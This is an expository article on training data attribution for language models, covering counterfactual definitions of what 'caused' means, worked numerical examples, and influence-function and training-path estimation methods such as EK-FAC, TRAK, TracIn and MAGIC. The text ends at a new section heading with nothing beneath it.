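# Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data: corpus searches and controlled experiments

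## What it means for training data to cause an output

Training data attribution is the study of how much particular training examples contributed to what a machine-learning model does. For a language model, the examples are mostly documents, such as web pages, books, code, scientific papers and, late in training, sample conversations. When a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, flatters its user or writes insecure code, researchers try to establish which documents led it to do so. The answer would help developers debug unwanted behaviour and choose better data.

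Some researchers search a training corpus for the documents most responsible for one output. Others deliberately change the training data, train a model on the result and measure its behaviour. Both kinds of study lead to claims that "this data caused that behaviour", but "caused" can mean several things, which give answers that differ by a factor of hundreds.

### How a language model learns from text

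Before training a language model, developers split its training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. One tokenizer described in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) has a list of about 128,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) adjusted during training.

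Training moves the weights so that the tokens that really came next in the training text get more probability. The measure of failure is the loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A model that gives the right next token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 on that token; at a probability of 0.5 the loss falls to 0.69. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, write the goal of training as finding the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $N$ examples:

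$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i,\theta)$$

Here $\ell(z_i,\theta)$ is the loss on example $z_i$. Every example carries the same weight, $1/N$, in this average.

Nobody can solve for those weights directly, so training approaches them in small steps. At each step the training program draws a batch of $B$ examples and computes the gradient of their loss, which is the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

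$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch } t} \nabla \ell(z_i,\theta_t)$$

The number $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. A document affects the model directly at the steps where it appears in the batch, and indirectly at every later step, because later gradients depend on the weights it helped to change. The final weights don't record which document caused which change, which is why attribution is a research problem.

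Developers run this procedure in stages, on very different amounts of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because all its training data is public. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a pretraining stage on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, a midtraining stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of training on long documents. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally undergoes reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own attempts and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts the post-training data of the Olmo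 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under one per cent of the pretraining data. A behaviour of the finished assistant can originate in any of these stages.

Training also depends on chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A single number, the seed, fixes these random choices. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, since the same data with another seed will generally give different weights. Some research groups release models trained with several seeds so that others can study the variation. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses one such set, five copies of the small GPT-2 model that a Stanford team trained on the same corpus with different seeds. To show that a document changed a model,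 researchers have to separate the document's effect from this variation.

### Supporting documents and contributing documents

Suppose someone asks a model for the diameter of the Moon and it answers "3,475 kilometers". An astronomy page giving that figure supports the answer, but this doesn't show that the page contributed to the model giving it.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* to separate two uses of the word "attribution" from different research fields, which they call corroborative and contributive. Corroborative attribution means finding sources that state the same thing as the output, whether word for word, in paraphrase or by implication. Such a source need not be in the training data, and it would support the same answer equally well if another model had given it. Contributive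 attribution is limited to training data and compares the model with a counterfactual one, the model that would have resulted if the training data had differed in a stated way. A document counts if training without it would have changed what the model does.

Whether a training document supports a model's answer is a separate question from how much it influenced that answer. Suppose a model is asked for the diameter of the Moon. If its training data contains a thousand copies of an encyclopaedia entry that gives the figure, each copy supports the answer, but removing one would change almost nothing. A table of the diameters of Jupiter's moons doesn't include the figure, but it could well help the model learn to answer questions about diameter in kilometres. Text search finds supporting documents easily, but a training document containing the same sentence as the output is only evidence of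 where the model might have got it.

A causal claim must also specify what would have changed about the model. Let $f$ be any number computed from the trained weights that measures the behaviour, such as the loss on a particular answer, the probability of a correct reply, or the share of conversations in which the model flatters. The choice of $f$ affects which changes count as effects. Worledge and colleagues imagine removing a source and retraining the model. If the new model answered "3,475,000 meters", the loss on the original wording could have changed a good deal, but the claim would be the same. If it answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the content would have changed. Both can count as effects under a measure based on loss, but only the second does under a measure that compares meanings.

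### The counterfactuals behind "caused"

Once $f$ is chosen, we must also specify how the data would have been different before we can say "this data caused that behaviour". Let $D$ be the training set and $\theta(D)$ the weights that training on it produces. Since those weights depend on the seed, each $f$ below is an average over seeds.

- Remove one example $z$. The change is $f(\theta(D \setminus z)) - f(\theta(D))$, the leave-one-out effect of $z$.
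- Remove a whole group $S$ at once. The change is $f(\theta(D \setminus S)) - f(\theta(D))$, the group effect of $S$.
- Reweight one example slightly. Let $z$ count $1+\varepsilon$ times in the loss while every other example counts once, and call the resulting weights $\theta_\varepsilon$. The quantity of interest is the derivative $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$.
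- Add new examples $A$. The change is $f(\theta(D \cup A)) - f(\theta(D))$.
- Replace part of the mix. If $w$ describes the proportions of the various kinds of text and $w'$ a different set of proportions, the change is $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, describe removal, reweighting and replacement in nearly this form, and warn that an estimate for one of these actions does not support a conclusion about another. Removal is a special case of reweighting, since setting $\varepsilon = -1$ takes the example out of the loss. But the derivative gives only the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$, and the slope may change before $\varepsilon$ reaches $-1$.

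Each of these leaves something open. Removing an example, for instance, can mean training a new model from random weights without it, or continuing to train the existing model without it. Bae and colleagues point out that for neural networks the two can produce different models, so they are separate questions and neither is just an approximation of the other. Removing a large group also shortens the corpus, and somebody has to decide whether the new model trains on fewer tokens, repeats the remaining text or gets other text instead. Matlin and colleagues therefore count the replacement data and the training budget as part of the claim. They also note that the same data may have one effect early in training and another late, once the model has learned whatever the data presupposes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces some of its own training text, and *Data Attribution in Adaptive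 Learning* (2026) observes that in such settings changing one example can change the data that comes after it.

The same paper separates the quantity being asked about from the method used to approximate it, a distinction worth adopting from the start. A method may compute its target badly, or it may compute it well when the target isn't what the reader had in mind.

### One fact in twenty documents

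An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a corpus contains $n$ documents stating some fact, and that each of them, independently of the others, has a 0.2 chance of getting the fact into the model. The model answers correctly if at least one succeeds, so the probability of a correct answer is

$$f = 1 - 0.8^{\,n}$$

With $n = 20$ this comes to 0.988. Real models do not follow so neat a formula, but it illustrates diminishing returns. In the reweighting row below, a document with weight 1.5 counts as 1.5 documents.

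| Change to the data | Change in the probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Remove one of the 20 documents | −0.003 |
| Remove all 20 | −0.988 |
| Give one of the 20 slightly more weight | +0.0026 per unit of added weight |
| Add one document to a corpus that has none | +0.2 |
| Add a 21st document | +0.002 |
| Replace all 20 with vaguer ones that succeed with chance 0.1 | −0.110 |

Judged by removal, any one of the twenty documents hardly caused the model to know the fact, since the model would have answered correctly 98.6 per cent of the time without it. Yet adding the same document to a corpus that lacked the fact would have raised the probability of a correct answer from zero to one in five. The document's effect depends on whether the other nineteen are present.

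The effects of single documents also do not add up to the effect of the group. Removing one document lowers the probability of the correct answer by 0.003, so twenty separate removals sum to about 0.06, but removing all twenty together lowers it by 0.988. In this example, the 0.06 is the share of training runs in which exactly one document succeeded, so that the correct answer depended on that document alone. In another 93 per cent of runs, two or more succeeded, and removing any single document would have changed nothing. Summing the effects of adding each document alone overestimates the group effect, because twenty additions at 0.2 each would give an impossible probability of 4.

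Many attribution methods estimate the effect of a set of documents by summing the effects of its members. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) state that the methods in *Bergson*, their software library for attribution, approximate leave-one-out effects and assume that removing a set has roughly the same effect as the sum of its members' single removals. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, object that examples seldom act independently. Their main example is near-duplicates, where adding both documents does roughly what adding one would do. Removing either one alone therefore changes little, and the sum understates the effect of removing both. The sum can also overstate the joint effect. Suppose a model learns who wrote a book from one document and where that author was born from another, and needs both to answer a question about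 the birthplace of the book's author. Removing either document leaves the model unable to answer, so the two single effects add up to twice the joint effect.

Web text is repetitive, so widely known information usually appears in many documents. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses this redundancy to distinguish memorising rare text from learning common text. It defines memorisation as the gain in a model's accuracy on a document when that document is included in the training set. Common text scores low by design, because removing one copy of a widely repeated text has only a minor effect on how well the model predicts it. The same property can be a problem when deciding how much to pay data owners. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) objects that leave-one-out scores can fail to reflect the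 value of owners who hold nearly identical data, and can shrink towards zero for everyone when there are many sources.

One response is to measure a document's effect against more than one set of other documents. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) contrasts the leave-one-out effect, which considers only the full training set minus the document, with the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages the document's effect over subsets of the other data of every size. In the invented example, each document's Shapley value is 0.049, and the twenty values do sum to 0.988. Computing it exactly for a real corpus would take a separate training run for every possible subset. Zhang and colleagues use a variant that needs far fewer runs. They train a few hundred models on random quarters of the data and compare those that included a document with those that did not. In the example, about a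 quarter of the other nineteen documents would be present on average, and one document's effect would be 0.075. The same document therefore scores 0.003, 0.049 or 0.075, and all three figures are correct because each is measured against different sets of other documents.

Small effects are also hard to measure. To detect a drop of 0.003 at two standard errors, an experimenter who scores each model as right or wrong would need about 12,000 runs with the document and 12,000 without. About 1,400 pairs of runs are enough if both runs in a pair share their random choices and the other nineteen documents succeed or fail alike in both. That is an idealised case, but real studies pair their runs for the same reason. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test on 1,024 short training sequences. For each of 50 seeds, the experimenters trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models each missing a different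 sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs. All runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and data order.

### Two questions, two kinds of study

Courts distinguish between whether something can cause a harm and whether it did so in a particular case. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate this with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused the diabetes of the particular women in the test cases. The court held that they had not shown the general claim for the three lower doses, left it open for the highest, and found the particular claim unproven. Statisticians treat the general question as one about the effects of causes, and a trial with a treated and an untreated group can answer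 it. The particular question is about the causes of an effect that has already happened. Dawid and Musio argue that answering it requires a counterfactual, namely whether the woman would have developed diabetes if she had not taken the drug, and that data never answer this completely.

Corpus searches address the particular kind of question. A search starts from a query (a prompt and the output whose origin is in doubt) and ranks the documents in an existing corpus by how much each seems to have influenced that output. Controlled experiments address the general kind. The experimenter trains models that differ only in a chosen part of the data, often by adding synthetic documents (texts written for the experiment in the style of ordinary training text), and compares how the models behave. These documents need not come from a real corpus, since the question is how data of this kind would affect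 a model.

A developer can retrain a model from the same seed without a given document, whereas a doctor can't rerun a patient's life without the drug. But both corpus searches and controlled experiments still require a choice of counterfactual. If an experimenter adds the twenty documents of the invented example to a corpus that lacks the fact, the model's accuracy goes from 0 to 0.988. If the corpus already had twenty such documents, the same addition would raise accuracy by only about 0.011, which could be misread as evidence that such documents have no effect. A search that scores each document by the effect of removing it alone would give each of the twenty a tiny score, though it could still rank them all above the millions of documents with no effect. That ranking may be enough to find the sources, but it doesn't help much in predicting how the model would behave if all twenty were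 removed.

Ettinger and colleagues report that the base training of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, most of it on 1,024 processors. Repeating that once for each document in the corpus is impractical, so a corpus search has to estimate a document's effect without retraining the model. Influence functions, the best-known tool for this, use the existing model's gradients to estimate the reweighting derivative.

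## Estimating the effect of a document without retraining

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel used them in the 1970s to study how much a single observation can change an estimate. Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The calculation needs only the trained weights and some derivatives of the loss at those weights.

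### Deriving the formula

Start from the average loss that training minimises, and let example $z$ count $1+\varepsilon$ times:

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i,\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,\ell(z,\theta)\right]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ these are the original weights $\theta^\star$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$:

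$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_\varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Now differentiate this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$. As $\varepsilon$ changes the weights move, and the sum changes by the curvature of the loss times that movement. The second term contributes the gradient of $z$. The two contributions have to cancel:

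$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{N}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^\star) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^\star)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by its inverse enlarges the shift in directions where the loss is nearly flat and shrinks it in directions where the loss rises steeply. In the flat directions, the weights can move a long way without raising the loss much.

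The last step carries the shift in the weights over to the behaviour $f$, usually the loss on the query. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta^\star)$$

This is the influence function, the product of the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the example gradient. Setting $\varepsilon = -1$ gives the predicted effect of removing $z$ and changes the minus sign to a plus.

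Sign conventions differ between papers, which causes confusion. If $f$ is the query's loss, a negative derivative means that more weight on $z$ lowers the loss, so $z$ is helpful. Many papers flip the sign so that helpful examples get positive scores. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Measuring $f$ as a log-probability instead of a loss also flips the sign. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect of adding an example instead of removing one, which to first order only reverses the sign. The factor $1/N$ is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect rankings.

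### An example with four numbers

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, and training fits it to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising half the squared error, $(\theta - x)^2/2$. The best fit is the mean, 4.

The gradient of the loss on the 10 at $\theta = 4$ is $4 - 10 = -6$, the Hessian is 1 and $N$ is 4, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 shifts $\theta$ by $-6/4 = -1.5$, to 2.5. Refitting to 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

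Suppose the query's correct value is 3. Its loss at $\theta = 4$ is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the loss by $1 \times -1.5 = -1.5$. That would put the loss at −1, but a squared error can't be negative. The true change is 0, because the fit moves from one unit above the target to one unit below it.

The prediction has two errors. First, the fit follows the curve $\theta_\varepsilon = (16 + 10\varepsilon)/(4 + \varepsilon)$, which gets steeper as $\varepsilon$ falls towards −1, so a straight line with the curve's slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ underestimates the change in the fit. Second, the query's loss is a parabola with its minimum at 3, so a straight line with the parabola's slope at 4 keeps falling as the fit drops below 3, where the true loss rises. Both lines are good approximations for a small change. For example, cutting the weight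 of the 10 by a tenth changes the query's loss by −0.142, and the formula gives −0.15.

The same calculation for each of the four numbers looks like this:

| Number removed | Predicted fit | True fit | Predicted change in query loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5.00 | +0.75 | +1.50 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.67 | +0.50 | +0.89 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.00 | −1.50 | 0 |

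Every predicted amount is wrong, but the order is right, and the order is enough for a corpus search. The table also shows that influence is different from resemblance. The 3 matches the query exactly, but removing it does less harm than removing the 1, because the 1 does more to offset the pull of the 10.

Removing one document from a corpus of millions is a much smaller step. For a mean, the predicted shift is too small by a fraction $1/N$, which is a quarter here and a millionth with a million examples. Removing a large group makes the error large again. If the training set held 250,000 copies of each number, summing the predictions for all the copies of 10 would again give a fit of 2.5, while the true fit would be 2.

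### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it.

Multiplying the query gradient by the inverse Hessian once and reusing the resulting vector reduces the computation, because scoring each document then takes only that document's gradient and a dot product. Koh and Liang computed the vector by an iterative method, which approximates $H^{-1}v$ through repeated multiplications by the Hessian without constructing the matrix itself. But each iteration takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer often requires thousands of iterations. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest models on which anyone had used influence functions before their work were image models with 300 million weights.

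Grosse and colleagues handled a model with 52 billion weights by using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). They first replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, which always has an inverse. Here $G$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, derived by treating the model's outputs as a linear function of its weights, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number called the damping. They then simplify $G$ as follows.

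1. They ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own block of the matrix.
2. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its outputs. Treating $a$ and $s$ as independent gives $G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$, where $A$ and $S$ are the averages of $aa^\top$ and $ss^\top$, and $\otimes$ builds a large matrix from every product of their entries. To invert the large matrix, it is enough to invert the two small ones.
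3. They keep the directions that $A$ and $S$ pick out, but measure the curvature along each direction afresh from sampled gradients. This last correction is what distinguishes EK-FAC from the older K-FAC.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have about 280 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 34 million. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. They applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, not to the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

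The remaining difficulty is obtaining the gradients of the training documents. Each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing one per document would take too much space, and recomputing them all for each query is slow. Grosse and colleagues either computed each document's gradient once for dozens of queries, or computed gradients only for documents that shared distinctive words with the query. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

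Compression gets around the storage problem. In *TRAK* (2023), Park and colleagues multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it to a few thousand numbers or fewer, which roughly preserves dot products. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) writes out the resulting score. If $\phi_i$ is the shortened gradient of training example $i$, and $\Phi$ the table of all of them, the score is

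$$\tau_i = \phi(q)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \; Q_i$$

where $Q_i$ is larger for examples the model still predicts badly. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ stands in for the Hessian and is small enough to invert. The random matrix itself is a burden. For 300 million weights and an output of 1,024 numbers it would fill more than a terabyte, so the TRAK software generates it in blocks and discards each block after use.

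Too much compression can destroy the ranking. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses this mathematically for a simplified model with $d$ weights and a projection to $k$ numbers. The influence of a truly related example shrinks in proportion to $k/d$, but that of unrelated examples shrinks more slowly, so below a certain $k$ the two become indistinguishable.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combine several of these ideas in a method called TrackStar. For a training document or query $x$ it computes

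$$g_x = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla\ell(x,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z,q) = \frac{g_z \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_z\rVert\,\lVert g_q\rVert}$$

The pieces work in this order:

1. Take the gradient of the loss, over all tokens of a training document but only over the answer's tokens for a query.
2. Divide each component by $\sqrt{V}$. The optimizer, the program that updates the weights, keeps a running estimate $V$ of the squared gradient of each weight, and dividing by its root stops a few weights with very large gradients from dominating. It also brings the score closer to what training did, since common optimizers such as Adam divide by the same kind of quantity.
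3. Multiply by a random matrix $P$, which leaves 65,536 numbers.
4. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ replaces the Hessian. Chang and colleagues noticed that the top documents tended to imitate the wording of the question template, so they built $R$ from a mixture of training gradients and query gradients. This turns down about 1,000 components that all the queries share.
5. Scale both vectors to length 1 and take their dot product.

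Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million documents (160 billion tokens) and computed these vectors for every document. The index holds about 24 trillion numbers, but each document needs processing only once because every later query can reuse the index.

Scaling each gradient to length 1 keeps documents with unusually large gradients from ranking near the top for every query. The score then no longer estimates how much the query's loss would change. It is closer to that change relative to how much the document disturbs the model overall. In the four-number example, each gradient is a single number, so after scaling, the 1, the 2 and the 3 would all score +1 and the 10 would score −1. The direction of a gradient with 65,536 numbers carries far more information, but scaling still removes its size.

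Retraining an 8-billion-weight model without each document in turn was infeasible, so Chang and colleagues tested the rankings by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved document and measuring the change in the probability of the answer. This "tail-patch" test measures the effect of adding a document at the end of training, not of removing it from the corpus. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a document may score highly because it shares some feature with the query other than the one under study.

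Another approach needs less compute and starts from the output rather than the training documents. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train one copy of the model towards the output in question and another away from it, then look for the training texts whose loss changes most. The method relies on the fact that, when $f$ is a loss, swapping the query and the training example in the influence formula leaves the result unchanged.

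### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Both assumptions hold for the four numbers, but not for a language model. Large networks usually have many settings of the weights that fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and the matrix describing its curvature has no inverse. Developers also stop training while the loss is still falling, to save money or to avoid fitting the data too closely. The gradient is then not zero, although the derivation assumes it is, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

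Experiments confirmed the worry. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of retraining image classifiers. The estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks and often wrong in deep, wide ones. They also depended heavily on the choice of test image and on weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. The cause of the fragility was still unclear, so Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined such experiments, and the procedures researchers use to validate the estimates, in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023).

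The most useful diagnosis is the 2022 paper by Bae and colleagues, which divides the gap between the estimate and true leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start.** The formula describes a small move from the existing weights, while retraining begins from random ones and may end in a different minimum.
- **Proximity.** Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the existing weights.
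- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, retraining to the minimum would also include the effect of training for longer.
- **Linearisation.** The formula replaces a curve with a straight line, as in the four-number example.
- **Solver error.** The inverse Hessian is only approximate.

They measured each part on tasks that included image classification and language modelling. Warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of the gap. For most networks, linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller. So a better approximation of the Hessian would not have closed the gap, because the formula was a fairly accurate estimate of something other than the effect of retraining.

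Bae and colleagues also worked out what that question is. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function, and for weights $\theta^s$ at which training stopped it is

$$\theta^s_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,\ell(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\right]$$

The term $D_i$ penalizes changes to the model's output on training example $i$, and the last term penalizes changes to the weights. With $\varepsilon = -1$, this describes making the finished model worse at predicting $z$ while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. Unlike the original definition, this one makes sense even if the loss has no unique minimum or training stopped early.

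Bae and colleagues argue that this is often good enough, for example for finding mislabelled examples. They consider the non-convergence gap an advantage of the formula, since someone asking about one example does not want the effect of extra training mixed in. I think that defence holds for debugging a finished model but is weaker for claims about what a model would have become without some of its data. Grosse and colleagues, who tested EK-FAC against this response function and not against retraining, expect the method to miss cases where a document helped trigger a large reorganisation of the model during training.

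### Following the path of training

Other methods do without the assumption of a minimum by looking at the steps that training actually took. The simplest is TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. If one step of training uses only example $z$, the weights move by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$, and to first order the query's loss changes by

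$$-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$$

Adding this up over every step that used $z$ and flipping the sign gives the total reduction in the query's loss at those steps. This doesn't require inverting a Hessian. But the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the single-example assumption unrealistic, because real training uses many examples per step and more complicated updates. Saving the weights at every step is also impractical, so the usual version adds up gradient products at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this can make the estimate less accurate. The compute required grows with the number of checkpoints.

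TracIn also leaves out what happens to a change after the step that made it. Later steps respond to the altered weights and partly undo the alteration. For plain gradient descent with batches of $B$ examples, removing $z$ from step $t$ alone shifts the final weights by approximately

$$\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$$

Each bracket is the effect of one later step. In a direction with curvature 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the shift by 0.9, so 12 per cent of it is left after twenty steps. In a flat direction, where the curvature is zero, the shift does not shrink. Computing this product exactly is called unrolling, and it requires the weights from every step. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew of no case in which exact unrolling had been done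 on a model with more than 300,000 weights.

Their own method, SOURCE, cuts the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. The long product then collapses into a formula. Over a segment of $K$ steps of size $\eta$, an example's effect in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is its gradient times

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

divided by $N$. Where the curvature is high this is about $1/\sigma$, as in the ordinary influence function. Where it is low the factor levels off at $\eta K$, because training had no time to move further. The curve closely resembles $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, which is the damped inverse Hessian. Damping therefore has a meaning beyond making the matrix invertible: it represents a training run of limited length. SOURCE costs about as many times more than an EK-FAC influence function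 as there are checkpoints, six in the paper's experiments, which went up to a GPT-2 model with 120 million weights.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly instead of approximating it. It fixes the model's starting weights and the data order, then differentiates backwards through the entire training run to find how the query's loss changes with the weight given to each example. Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by removing random 1 per cent portions of the data, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the real ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights. On Gemma-2B, TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

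For small random removals in these fine-tuning runs, the errors of other methods evidently came from how they estimated the slope, rather than from the straight-line approximation illustrated by the four-number example. MAGIC also uses a straight line, yet it predicts the effects of these removals accurately. The approximation becomes less reliable with larger removals, and MAGIC's accuracy drops when a fifth of the data is removed.

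Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. For the larger Olmo 3 model, whose base training took 47 days, a single query would occupy the same machines for 141 to 235 days. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the slope only a little, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying technique and used it on models of up to two billion weights, describes how to modify training to make it smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom offer a simpler workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, though data from those steps then gets no score.

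Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to handle many queries with less computation. One backward pass can compute the slopes for any weighted combination of queries, so they make a few well-chosen passes and reconstruct the slopes for each query from the results. Using fewer passes makes the estimates much less accurate. When they fine-tuned a 92-million-weight language model and studied 500 queries, a separate pass for each query gave a correlation of 0.995 with retraining. The best method reached 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50.

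Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the less compute-intensive path-following methods in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They left one example out of a single training step, reran the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the measured effect with the methods' estimates. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW, which smooths the gradient over time and rescales it for each weight. At the lowest learning rate (step size) tested, correcting the formula for AdamW raised the correlation between estimated and measured effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2. At a learning rate twelve times higher, the correlation for Llama was only 0.28, even with the correction.

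The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. In the small image models, estimates for examples near the end were close to perfect. A document from early in pretraining is followed by a very long run of steps, and Deng and colleagues did not test anything of that length. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting the data.

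### Sampling nearby models

Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian in another way. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained model with a cloud of slightly different models around it, in which weights with a lower training loss are more likely. The influence of example $z$ on the query is then

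$$-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell(z,\theta),\, f(\theta)\big)$$

taken over the cloud. If the nearby models that predict $z$ well also tend to predict the query well, more weight on $z$ should lower the query's loss. For a model with a single well-defined minimum, the leading term of this expression is the ordinary influence function. In the four-number example it predicts a change of −1.47 from removing the 10, almost the same as −1.5 and just as far from the truth, because the covariance is still only a slope.

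To sample the cloud, Kreer and colleagues run further training steps with added noise and a pull back towards the original weights. At each sampled point they record the loss on every training example and every query, then compute the covariances from these losses. The method works for any kind of layer and can score individual tokens with little compute. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

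Kreer and colleagues report that the method predicts the results of retraining about as well as the best classical influence functions. It suits a small number of queries because it doesn't require preparing a Hessian first. But it has to run every candidate document through every sampled model, which rules out searching hundreds of billions of tokens. Sampling models around a large network's original weights is also known to be difficult, and there is no settled way to choose how strongly to keep the samples near those weights, which affects what the score means.

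### From an assistant back to its pretraining data

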